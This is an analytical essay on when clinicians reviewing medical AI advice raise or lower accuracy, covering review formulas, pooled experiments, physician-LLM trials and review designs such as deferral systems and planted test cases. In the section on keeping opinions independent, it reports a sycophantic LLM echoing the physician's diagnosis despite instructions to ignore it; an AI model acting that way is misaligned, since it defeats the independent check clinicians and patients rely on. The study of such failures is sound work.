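Clinicians can miss most of an AI's errors and still improve its results, as long as they correct more errors than they introduce. Whether they do depends on the AI as well as on the clinicians.

### When review adds accuracy

Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *c* the correction rate and *m* the mistaken override rate. A reviewed case can end with the right answer in two ways. Either the AI was right and the clinician left its answer alone, or the AI was wrong and the clinician replaced its answer with the right one. Adding the two gives the accuracy after review:

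*a*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

This is higher than *a* only if (1 − *a*)*c* exceeds *am*. Emanuel's example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time relies on this condition.

Suppose a clinician corrects 40% of an AI's wrong outputs and changes 5% of its right ones to wrong. The table shows the results when she reviews 1,000 cases, once with a weaker AI and once with a stronger one.

| | AI right in 70% of cases | AI right in 90% of cases |
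|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 300 | 100 |
| Errors she corrects | 120 | 40 |
| Errors she introduces | 35 | 45 |
| Errors after review | 215 | 105 |
| Accuracy after review | 78.5% | 89.5% |

The clinician is equally careful with both AIs, yet she raises the weaker one's accuracy by 8.5 points and lowers the stronger one's by half a point. She breaks even when the AI's accuracy is *c*/(*c* + *m*), or about 89%. Above that, she changes more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones.

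The mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues can be used to estimate how often radiologists corrected wrong AI suggestions and how often they changed right ones, if every departure from a right suggestion counts as a mistake. The break-even AI accuracy was about 72% for the very experienced radiologists and 49% for the inexperienced ones. Inexperienced radiologists would therefore lower the accuracy of any system that was right more than half the time.

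Both rates will probably change as AI improves. A better system makes fewer obvious mistakes, so the remaining ones may be harder to notice and the correction rate may fall. But clinicians who get used to a good tool may override it less, and so spoil fewer of its right answers. If the clinician in the table spoiled only 1% of right answers, her break-even point would rise to almost 98%.

Emanuel and his co-authors expect clinicians to keep overriding good advice. According to Medical Economics, they cite algorithm aversion, which about 75% of studies on the subject have found and which is strongest among highly trained experts. But the experiments on wrong advice mostly found that clinicians accepted too much of it. Both problems can occur in the same clinic, and the formula requires the rates at which the same clinicians, using the same tool, override good advice and accept wrong advice.

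### Weighing errors by the harm they do

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2026) weighted errors by severity, whereas the results so far count every error equally. It tested AI advice on questions that general physicians had sent to specialists, and counted a moderate error as 8 mild ones and a severe error as 24.

With these weights, the clinician's review of the stronger AI can reduce harm even though it lowers accuracy. She corrects 40 errors and introduces 45. If 20 of the corrected errors were severe and 20 were mild, she removes 500 units of harm (20 × 24 + 20 × 1). If all 45 errors she introduces are mild, she adds 45 units, so her review reduces total harm by 455 units.

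Far less than this is enough for review to reduce total harm. If review corrects 40 errors and introduces 45, it reduces total harm if the corrected errors are, on average, over 12.5% more harmful than the introduced ones. In Emanuel's example, where the physician corrects 10 errors and introduces about 100, the corrected errors would have to be about ten times as harmful.

The weights can also make review look worse. If the 40 errors the clinician corrected were all mild and only 2 of the 45 the clinician introduced were severe, review would remove 40 units of harm and add 91.

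The weights in NOHARM don't come from patients' views of how many mild harms equal a severe one, so a hospital can't adopt them without checking that they suit its own decision. Wu and colleagues searched a range of weights and took the lowest that gave a stable ranking of AI models. That is a sensible way to rank models, but a hospital deciding who reviews insulin doses would need to state how heavily it weighs a severe episode of low blood sugar against milder harms.

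### What the pooled experiments found

People often confuse two claims about human-AI teams. The first is that clinicians do better with AI than without it. The second is that the team does better than either the clinician or the AI alone. There is good evidence for the first claim. The claim that humans make AI's results worse concerns the second.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured people alone, AI alone and people using AI. The paper expressed the differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the individual results. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

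| Comparison | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against the human alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the human alone was better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI alone was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

A vendor could quote the first row and Emanuel the last, and both would report the study correctly. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* explains why the first row is an easy test to pass when the AI is more accurate than the person. The person could beat their unaided score by accepting everything the AI says, and then there would be little reason, apart from law and ethics, to involve them.

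Two experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, which Vaccaro and colleagues describe, show the difference between the last two rows. Both experiments used the same interface and pool of participants, and the AI was right 73% of the time in each. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to follow it every time. People classifying pictures of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either people or the AI alone.

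By the review formula, these people must have changed at least 5.5% of the AI's right answers on hotel reviews to wrong ones, since accuracy fell from 73% to 69%. The share is higher if they also corrected any wrong answers. On birds, accuracy rose from 73% to 90%, so they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's wrong answers, and more if they changed any right ones to wrong ones.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This is a plausible guess. If it holds in medicine, a kidney specialist might improve an AI's advice about kidney disease but worsen its advice about skin disease. Rules about who must review which advice would then need to be more specific than "a clinician".

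The averages combine very different results. An estimated 98% of the variation in how the combination compares with the better partner alone reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. Participants included doctors, students and people doing paid online tasks. Medical Economics reports that 20 or more of the experiments were medical, so most of the evidence comes from outside medicine. Nearly all of it also predates the trials of physicians using LLMs.

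In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the work in advance, giving some parts to the AI and others to the person. Their average effect was positive (+0.22), but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87. The study therefore shows that having a person decide after seeing the AI's output works poorly when the AI is better than the person, but it provides very little evidence about other arrangements.

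Comparing the combination with the better partner is also a strict test, because researchers learn which partner was better only after the experiment, whereas a hospital has to choose beforehand. A hospital that wrongly concludes that the AI is better and removes the clinician loses more than the pooled average suggests.

The type of task also mattered. Teams did worse than the better partner when choosing between fixed options (−0.27), but did better on average when creating something, such as a text or an image (+0.19, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.48). Medicine involves both kinds of work. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* compared texts about end-of-life care in an intensive care unit. Health professionals rated an estimated 85% of the physician-revised AI drafts 4 or higher for medical validity, compared with 65% of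 the drafts physicians wrote alone and 53% of those AI wrote alone. These results fit the pattern, but the study was small, took place at one hospital and used invented scenarios.

The other synthesis that Emanuel and his co-authors cite is a 2025 meta-analysis of 52 clinical studies by Liu and colleagues. Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* reports that clinicians using AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but that fewer than half of the teams did better than either the clinician or the AI alone. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* adds that teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other.

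Emanuel and his co-authors treat this as support for their view, since the teams did not outperform AI alone on average. But a team can fail to outperform the AI without doing worse than it. If the two do about equally well, a hospital could keep the clinician for other reasons, such as accountability, without losing accuracy, though it would still have to pay for her time.

According to epocrates, the paper makes an exception for radiology, where it argues that AI and humans work best together because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. This is consistent with Vaccaro and colleagues' third row, and it means the argument for autonomy depends on showing, for each task, that AI alone reliably beats physicians.

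### Physicians working with a language model

Ethan Goh and his colleagues ran the two best-known trials of physicians using an LLM. Both used GPT-4, which newer models surpassed long ago, so the trials are better evidence of how physicians use LLMs than of what LLMs can do now.

In their trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult written cases. All could use their normal references, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders who did not know which physicians had used GPT-4 scored their possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

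Clinicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment, the difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. As Sánchez points out, this interval rules out a large benefit but leaves room for a modest one. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The gap between GPT-4 alone (92%) and physicians using it (76%) is only partly due to physicians failing to make full use of the AI, though commentators often cite it as proof of that failure. The researchers refined their prompt over several attempts and pasted in the whole case with its questions, while the physicians improvised their prompts. The result for GPT-4 alone also comes from only three runs through six cases. Its lead over physicians without AI was 16 points, with a confidence interval of 2 to 30.

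Nobody knows how much of the gap came from poor prompts and how much from physicians dismissing good suggestions. Sánchez notes that the trial tested neither explanation. The distinction matters for policy because a hospital could fix poor prompts by sending the patient's record to the AI automatically, but that would not help when a physician reads the right diagnosis and rejects it. Goh and colleagues warn against using their result to justify AI diagnosis without a physician's oversight, since clinicians had selected and summarised the facts in every case.

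The results were better for physicians in the trial of management decisions. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (2024; journal version 2025), Goh, Gallo and colleagues asked 92 physicians what they would do next in five cases. Such questions often have several good answers. For example, a physician who finds a lung nodule by chance might reasonably order an immediate biopsy if the patient is unlikely to return, but only repeat scans if the patient has little time to live.

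Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0%, those without it 35.7%, and GPT-4 alone 43.7%. After adjustment, having GPT-4 raised physicians' scores by 6.5 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone and physicians using it scored about the same, but the estimate was imprecise enough that either could have been ahead by 7 points or more. Physicians with GPT-4 also took about two minutes longer per case than those without it.

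The scoring limits what this trial can prove. Graders gave points for reasonable answers and took none away for wrong ones, so a physician who copied a bad suggestion along with three good ones lost no points. In terms of the review formula, the scores could reflect corrections but hardly any mistaken overrides. Longer answers also had more chances to earn points, and LLMs write long answers. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* lists scoring, tasks and available information among the possible reasons the two trials' results differed.

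A much larger Chinese study, *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), found the same order. It collected 2,250 treatment plans from 250 physicians at 98 institutions. Specialists had written down in advance what a good plan for each case should contain. The physicians' plans scored 53 out of 100 without help, 61 when they could search a medical knowledge base, and 66 with an AI system that drew on the same knowledge base. More than half of the 13-point gain came from being able to search the knowledge base.

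The AI's own plans were shorter than those of the physicians it had assisted but scored 19 points higher, so padding does not explain the lead. The score measures how fully a plan covers the specialists' requirements, so a surgeon may lose points for leaving out a step she considers obvious. Several authors work for the company that developed the system.

More recent reviews have reached broadly similar conclusions. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, summarise two meta-analyses from 2026 in which clinicians with LLMs did better on average than clinicians alone on several measures of diagnosis. The size of the benefit varied between models and kinds of case, and the risk of biased or selectively published studies was substantial. They also mention a trial by Everett and colleagues in which two ways of combining a clinician's opinion with an AI's both improved diagnosis,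 but neither clearly did better than the AI alone.

### NOHARM and the advice physicians left out

NOHARM corrects some of the weaknesses of the earlier trials. Its 100 cases are real electronic consultations from Stanford that physicians altered to protect patients' identities. For each case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions for benefit and harm. A plan loses points for omitting something important or recommending something harmful.

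Wu and colleagues first scored AI systems alone. Following a system's advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. These are harder for a reviewing clinician to catch, because she can see a dangerous drug in the advice but has to think of a missing test herself.

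In the physician study, which took place in April 2026, 101 generalists each wrote plans for six cases: two with ordinary references and no AI, two with GPT-5.4 available, and two with any tools they liked. Because each physician worked under all three conditions, differences in skill between doctors affect the comparison much less.

Physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI, but still lower than many AI systems did alone. Their transcripts help explain why. Only 72 of the 101 physicians sent the supplied assistant any messages. Those who did averaged 1.8 messages per case, and sending more was not associated with a better score. GPT-5.4 often made appropriate suggestions that physicians then left out of their plans.

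Wu and colleagues also compared responses by whether the physician had actually used AI, and found a larger gap. They don't treat this gap as causal, since physicians may have used the AI on different cases, or those who used it may have been better or worse doctors to begin with.

The researchers then worked out how the physicians' plans would have scored with every AI recommendation added. The combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' plans or the AI's advice in those conversations, because the physicians and the AI had each thought of things the other had missed. This is the best evidence so far that a clinician has something to add to a strong, recent model.

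The comparison does not show that the combined plans would have beaten the AI at its best, because the physicians had asked GPT-5.4 short questions and a careful prompt might have produced better answers. Adding all the recommendations together works for lists of tests and follow-up appointments, but it fails for a choice between surgery and waiting, where someone has to decide which adviser is right.

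Some features of the scoring probably favour AI. Eight LLMs proposed the actions that the raters then judged, so a good idea that occurred to a physician but to none of the LLMs would get no credit. The grading software often counted a step as missing if the plan only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a physician might well do without writing down. Wu and colleagues found that the software agreed with three physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with one another, but it is unclear whether a good generalist would write a complete plan.

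Research on pooled diagnoses supports the idea that people and AI make different mistakes. analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 2,100 written cases and 40,000 diagnoses. Groups of AI models did better than 85% of the human diagnosticians on average, but when the AI failed, humans often knew the answer. UCSF CODEX's *Human-AI collaboratives improve DxEx* reports that the combined diagnoses of one clinician and one LLM were more accurate than either's alone.

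In that study, the researchers simulated the groups by combining diagnoses. The clinicians did not review the AI's answers, so its mistakes could not mislead them. This independence is probably a large part of why the combination worked. A hospital that shows clinicians the AI's answer first and asks them to approve it loses some of that independence.

Emanuel and his co-authors are therefore right that clinicians who use AI in the ordinary way tend to do worse than a strong AI working alone. The case for inferring that clinicians have nothing to contribute is much weaker, because in NOHARM they did have something to contribute, but it was lost when they used AI in the usual way.

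### From better decisions to better health

All of these trials scored written answers. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 140 studies, found that researchers usually measured short-term task performance and seldom measured what happened to patients or the health system. Three studies of real care come closer to measuring those effects.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite Zeltzer and colleagues' study of 461 virtual visits as evidence that AI gives better recommendations than physicians who can see the AI's advice. The study used real patients, which is a clear improvement over actors and written cases. But physicians who can see advice may not read it. In NOHARM, for example, 29 physicians never messaged the assistant.

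If the physicians in those visits did not open the advice, the study compared an AI with unaided physicians and provides no evidence about physicians' review of AI advice. If they read good advice and rejected it, they made the kind of mistaken override that Emanuel worries about. A log of what each physician opened, and when, would help show which happened. Either way, the study compared recommendations, and better recommendations may not make patients healthier.

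The Kenyan primary care trial found better diagnoses but, as Hindustan Times reports, no significant fall in treatment failures. These results are easy to overinterpret in either direction.

A made-up example shows why both results can be true. Suppose 4% of patients are no better after treatment. A better decision at the visit could have prevented a quarter of these failures, and the rest happen because the illness doesn't respond to treatment or the patient stops taking the tablets. If AI corrects a fifth of the bad decisions, failures would drop from 4.0% to 3.8%. A trial would need about 147,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop. A panel grading the written decisions could detect the improvement with a tiny fraction of that number.

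The Kenyan result is compatible with a small benefit to patients. But it is evidence against the idea that improving clinicians' written decisions brings a large, prompt improvement in health, at least in ordinary primary care, where most people recover whatever the clinician decides. Large benefits are more likely where a wrong decision, such as missing a cancer, often does lasting damage. People are also most reluctant to let AI act alone in those cases.

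The Swedish MASAI trial addresses missed cancers. According to Sánchez's figures, the group screened with AI support had about one fewer cancer diagnosed between screenings for every 4,800 women than the group screened with standard double reading.

This outcome is a more direct measure of health than a score on a written plan, because a cancer found late is often harder to treat, but it does not measure deaths. The number of cancers detected is a poor guide by itself, because screening can also find slow-growing cancers that would never have caused trouble.

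MASAI and the Kenyan trial are good evidence about whether to give clinicians AI. Neither trial had a group in which AI worked alone, so they can't show whether adding a clinician makes the AI's results better or worse.

### A trial that would decide between the positions

The missing trial would assign patients to three groups and follow their health. A clinician alone would treat the first group, AI alone would treat the second, and in the third a clinician would approve or change each of the AI's decisions.

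Adjusting blood pressure tablets would be a reasonable task to start with, because readings show within weeks whether a dose is working and most mistakes can be corrected. Researchers could compare blood pressure after a year, along with falls, kidney injuries and emergency visits. A clinician would be on call for the patients in the AI group and would step in at danger signs agreed in advance. The researchers would have to report every intervention, because if clinicians stepped in often, the trial would not be testing the AI alone.

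The AI should also produce a recommendation for the patients whom clinicians treat alone, without showing it to anyone. The researchers could then see how often the clinician and the AI disagreed, and an independent panel could judge a sample of those cases. Together with the records from the reviewed group, this would give direct estimates of *a*, *c* and *m* in ordinary practice, which nobody has now.

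Assigning whole clinics to each group would be better than assigning individual patients, because a doctor who reads the AI's advice in the morning may remember it in the afternoon, when she is supposed to be working without it. Assigning clinics requires more patients, since patients at the same clinic resemble one another. Even without that increase, detecting a fall in serious events from 4% to 3% would take about 5,300 patients per group, or nearly 16,000 across three groups.

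If patients did best when a clinician reviewed the AI's advice, then at least for this task, better health would join accountability as a main reason for keeping that review. If they did as well or better with AI alone, people who want a clinician to decide every case would have to defend that rule on grounds other than health, and say how much worse health they would accept to keep it. A mixed result is quite likely, with AI alone doing better for straightforward patients and review helping those with several illnesses. That would favour giving AI more autonomy in some cases than in others, and suggest where to set the limits.

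How clinicians review the AI's advice would affect a trial's result. If doctors had to review 200 recommendations a day with only one button to click, the trial would mostly test whether they click it when tired. Supporters of human review should therefore help design the trial group in which clinicians review the advice, so that they cannot later blame a bad result on bad software.

Emanuel could object that AI improves faster than anyone can run such a trial, and that the model will be two generations old by the time the results come out. This is a real problem for a trial that takes three years to test one version. The researchers could instead keep the three groups running and replace the AI as new versions arrive, after checking each one silently. They would learn less about any single version, but they would find out whether the clinician's contribution was shrinking as the AI improved,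 as Emanuel predicts.

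## Ways to arrange human review so that it catches errors

A clinician may catch more or fewer of an AI's errors depending on when she sees its answer, what appears beside it and how many cases she has to check. A hospital can therefore test a review arrangement before relying on it, as it would test a new device. The aim is for clinicians to correct more of the AI's wrong answers without overriding more of its right ones, in the time they have.

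### Who gives the first opinion

Physicians defer more to an AI's suggestion when they see it first, according to research described by Columbia University, so one remedy is to have them answer before the AI does. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders. Seventy American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 that had been given special instructions.

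When the AI gave the second opinion, each case went like this:

1. The physician diagnosed the patient with ordinary references and wrote down her answer.
2. She pasted the case and her answer into the system, which had instructions to analyse the case independently.
3. The system displayed its own opinion and a summary of where the two agreed and disagreed, with a critique of each diagnosis.
4. She kept or revised her answer.

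In the other group, the physician pasted in the case and saw the AI's opinion before writing anything. She could then ask for the summary.

| | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physician with ordinary references | 75% | |
| AI gives the second opinion | 82% | 688 seconds |
| AI gives the first opinion | 85% | 631 seconds |
| AI alone | 87% | |

The difference of 3 points between the two orders could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher. Answering before seeing the AI's opinion took about a minute longer per case, or a minute and a half after the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions.

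Physicians who deferred to GPT-4 usually gained points because it did well on these cases and the researchers planted no errors. The same deference would lower their scores if the AI were wrong more often. The trial is therefore weak evidence about which order catches more errors. The 75% score is also based on the first answers of the physicians who later saw a second opinion, so some of their improvement may come from looking at the case twice.

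### Keeping the two opinions independent

Letting the physician answer first created another problem, because the AI then gave answers closer to hers. It had instructions to ignore her answer, but the answer was in the same conversation. In the 58 cases that Everett and colleagues examined, the AI's list of diagnoses, which was meant to be independent, contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when she had answered first, compared with 3% when the AI had. For recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The researchers connect this to sycophancy, the tendency of LLMs to agree with their users, which can develop when training rewards answers that people like.

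A hospital could probably prevent most of this by having the software send the case to the AI without the physician's answer, store both opinions, and only then display them together. This would take the physician no extra time, but the trial did not test it.

Independence matters because the summary is useful only if disagreement is a sign of error. Suppose the physician is right in 75% of 1,000 cases, the AI is right in 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Exactly one of them will be right in 300 cases. Those cases include 75 of the AI's 100 errors and 225 of the physician's 250, so a summary that sends her back to them points her to most of the errors. Both will be wrong in another 25 cases, and if they make the same mistake, the summary will show agreement. An AI that copies the physician will share more of her mistakes. Difficult cases can also mislead both of them, so real summaries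 will work less well than this one.

Nobody knows how much the summary contributed to the physicians' scores, because both groups could see it. Everett and colleagues credit the new design for the improvement over Goh's earlier trial, in which ordinary GPT-4 barely helped physicians with the same cases. But better prompts could explain much of the gain, because a facilitator showed participants how to paste in the whole case, and only 8% of them had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

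### Warnings and confidence signals

A warning beside the AI's answer could tell a physician which cases deserve a second look. The team behind the trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan tested one in 2026. Qazi and colleagues gave 72 physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw two cues, which the trial's registration describes:

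1. A line at the top of the panel gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes.
2. A coloured light showed how confident three LLMs were, on average, in that particular recommendation. Red meant that their confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange that it was above this but short of 100%, and green that it was 100%.

Physicians who saw the cues, a light and an accuracy figure, scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, scores on each of those rose by about 15 points. Physicians can read the light quickly, but a hospital would have to run three models on every recommendation. The trial cannot separate the effects of the light and the accuracy figure.

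The light may work less well in practice than it did in the study, because the researchers planted the errors in the advice, and an LLM may spot such errors more easily than ones that LLMs make. Models trained on similar text can share misconceptions, so all three raters, one of which was GPT-5.1 itself, could be confident in the same wrong diagnosis.

People are poor at noticing when an AI's stated confidence is wrong. In an experiment reported in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), only 26% of participants who used an overconfident AI realised that it was overconfident. Participants using this AI followed its wrong advice 41% of the time, compared with 28% for those whose AI gave accurate confidence levels. The overconfident AI still improved accuracy, but by 7 points instead of 12. *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice*, a study of decisions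 in organisations, found a similar but weaker pattern. Participants were right 40% of the time when wrong advice came with high confidence and 45% when it came with low confidence, a difference that could be due to chance.

A citation can also act as a confidence signal. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw an AI's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

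In 48 cases, the physician's first answer was right and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and physicians whom the AI had already persuaded may have judged its sources more favorably. But they suggest that a citation can mislead in much the same way as a green light, and Jabbour's heatmaps did not reliably protect clinicians either. A trial planned at UCSF will test different ways of displaying uncertainty, including when the AI's advice is misleading.

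### Choosing which cases a person reviews

A hospital that cannot review every output carefully may do better to review fewer of them. The clinician in the earlier example corrects 40% of the AI's wrong answers and changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones. Her break-even point of about 89% accuracy also applies to single cases, so her review helps only when the AI's chance of being wrong is above about 11%.

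The table shows what happens in 1,000 cases if the AI is right in 90% of them and the hospital can review 200. The last row applies if the software can find 200 cases that contain 60 of the AI's 100 errors.

| Cases reviewed | AI errors among them | Corrected | Introduced | Errors afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| All 1,000 | 100 | 40 | 45 | 105 |
| 200 at random | 20 | 8 | 9 | 101 |
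| 200 that the AI is likeliest to get wrong | 60 | 24 | 7 | 83 |

At three minutes a case, reviewing the selected cases takes 10 hours and reviewing every case takes 50. However, 40 errors reach patients unreviewed, and these will tend to be the ones the AI made confidently. A hospital should therefore also select cases by how much harm an error would do, and have a pharmacist review advice about a drug with a narrow margin of safety even when the AI has only a 2% chance of being wrong. It also needs to review a random sample of the remaining cases to estimate how many errors the selection misses.

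Software can learn which cases to send to a clinician. CoDoC, which Google DeepMind (2023) developed with Google Research, does this for medical images. *Enhancing diagnostic accuracy of medical AI systems via selective deferral to clinicians* lists three kinds of data that the developers collect for each past image: the AI's prediction, the clinicians' diagnosis and the patient's true condition. From these data, a second, smaller AI model learns at which confidence scores the first AI tends to be right more often than the clinicians. For each new image, the second model either accepts the first AI's prediction or passes the image to a clinician.

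CoDoC, a system from Google DeepMind, sends a case to a clinician when past results suggest she is more likely than the AI to be right. This is better than sending her the cases in which the AI is unsure, because she may be no better at those. On records from British breast screening, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual reading by two radiologists, without missing more cancers. But Google DeepMind describes the settings as hypothetical, since the test used decisions that people had already made.

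Later systems give clinicians some help with the cases the AI passes on. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a system in which an LLM hands over an uncertain case with a written guide to the main reasons for and against a diagnosis. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, let the software choose among accepting the AI's answer, asking a radiologist, and asking a radiologist who could also see the AI's advice. They used 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI.

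The AI alone, radiologists alone, and radiologists with the AI's advice were each right about 92% of the time. A system that chose among these three options for each case was right 97.5% of the time and sent 38% of cases to a person. A simpler version, without the option of showing radiologists the AI's advice, did no better than the AI alone. A version given only the disease in question also reached 97.5%, so most of the gain probably came from learning which option was best at recognising each disease. A hospital with good records might be able to write a rule by hand that assigns cases by disease.

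The result needs repeating on more patients. Sun and colleagues had to pool the radiologists' answers and treat them as one reader's, because different radiologists had read different images. A real department would have to decide whether to send a case to whichever radiologist is on duty or wait for the one who is good at that kind of case.

Breast screening provides evidence from actual care. MASAI used AI to sort mammograms by risk. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, describes a more recent prospective study that went further, with the AI ruling out about two-thirds of examinations as low risk and radiologists reading only the rest. The programme found 15% more cancers and called back nearly 15% more women for further tests. If the AI wrongly rates a cancer as low risk, no radiologist sees it, so only follow-up over the next few years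 would reveal the mistake.

### Holding advice until a physician has reviewed it

An AI that talks to patients could give wrong advice before any clinician sees the conversation. Google researchers tested a way to prevent this in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), using a restricted version of AMIE:

1. The AI interviews the patient by text. It may ask questions, but it must not give advice about that patient's own case.
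2. It writes a summary, with a proposed diagnosis and plan, for a primary care physician.
3. The physician reviews these later, changes them if necessary and takes responsibility for the decision.
4. Only then does the patient receive any individual advice.

The study used actors in 60 scenarios to compare the AI with two human groups, one of nurse practitioners and physician assistants and the other of physicians, who all took histories under the same restriction. Supervising physicians then reviewed everyone's work. The AI's histories, summaries and plans got better ratings than those of either human group, and so did the final decisions after review. Physicians also spent less time reviewing the AI's work than physicians in earlier research had spent on whole consultations.

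The clinicians had to take a history and then refuse to discuss it, which they do not normally do. The researchers acknowledge that the study probably understates what clinicians can do. The study also compared the AI with people under the same restriction, so it does not show how many of the AI's errors the supervising physicians caught.

Holding back the advice gives the physician time to think without a patient waiting on the line. But she reads the AI's diagnosis before forming her own, so she may defer to it. She could avoid this by reading the transcript and noting her own diagnosis before opening the AI's plan, though this would use up some of the time saved. She also sees only what the AI asked about, so she would sometimes need to contact the patient. Delay can also be dangerous, because a patient with chest pain needs to be told immediately to call an ambulance.

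### Recording a first judgement

Asking clinicians to commit to an answer before they see the AI's is one of the better-tested checks. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which reviews earlier research before testing similar methods on an LLM, reports that this reduces over-reliance, but it can also make people cling to their first answer. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists accepted the AI's correct advice in only 139 of the 1,384 cases they had got wrong (10%). They kept their own correct answer in 487 of 569 cases in which the AI was wrong (86%).

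The physicians in Chanda's study accepted correct advice much more often, in 64% of the cases they had got wrong. They resisted wrong advice 65% of the time. The two studies differed in too many ways to show why their results differed. A hospital that introduces this check should therefore measure how often its clinicians reject correct advice, as well as how often they resist wrong advice.

Reviewers who write down a first judgement before seeing the AI's advice also have to do the work without it, which removes most of the time savings the AI might have offered. The extra time is easier to justify for a suspected cancer than for a routine prescription renewal.

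### Measuring what reviewers change

If clinicians record a first answer before seeing the AI's advice, the hospital can log it with the AI's answer and the clinician's final one. Reviewers later establish the right answer for a sample of cases. The hospital can then check whether seeing the advice led each clinician to correct more mistakes than she introduced.

Chanda and colleagues kept such a record for 736 decisions. Physicians corrected 110 of their wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The AI had been wrong in 17 of those 23 cases, but in the other six it had agreed with the physician's original answer. Without the AI's answers in the record, those six errors would also have been attributed to the AI.

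It also helps to ask clinicians why they changed their minds. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents sometimes changed a rating because the AI had pointed out something they had missed, and about as often because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. A larger share of changes prompted by missed findings would suggest that the AI was getting residents to look more closely at the image.

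Researchers have used these logs to measure clinicians, but these studies did not test whether clinicians become more careful when they see their own results.

A single measurement can also go out of date as clinicians get used to the AI. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance had dealt with such changes. They separate four effects at any given time:

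- The immediate effect compares people using the tool for the first time with people who have never used it.
- The habituation effect compares people who have used it all along with people using it for the first time.
- The global effect is the sum of these two, and compares people who have always used the tool with people who never have.
- The skilling effect compares people who have just lost the tool with people who never had it.

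Suppose an AI raises accuracy by 6 points on the first day, but by only 2 points among clinicians who have used it for six months. The habituation effect is −4 points. Researchers who measured only the 2-point gain might conclude that the AI was nearly useless, when the problem was that clinicians had stopped checking it. If the same clinicians did 3 points worse without the AI than colleagues who had never used it, the skilling effect would be −3 points, a direct measure of deskilling.

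Wang and Baiocchi would measure all four by assigning some clinicians to use the tool throughout, some never to use it, some to start at different times and some to stop at different times. They have tried this design only in simulations, and it assumes the tool does not change during the trial. It would also need more clinicians than a simple comparison of two groups.

### Test cases with known answers

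A hospital could also mix test cases with known answers into a clinician's ordinary work. The software would show her a past case with a wrong AI recommendation, record what she did, and then tell her it was a test. It would have to block any order she wrote for that case so that it could never reach a pharmacy or a patient.

The main advantage of planting errors is speed, because the hospital doesn't have to wait for rare AI errors to turn up in ordinary work. If a clinician caught 15 of 30 planted errors, the hospital could estimate the clinician's correction rate at roughly 32% to 68%. That range is too wide to rank individual doctors, but testing ten clinicians with 30 errors each would give a useful estimate for a department. At three minutes per case, 30 cases would take a clinician an hour and a half.

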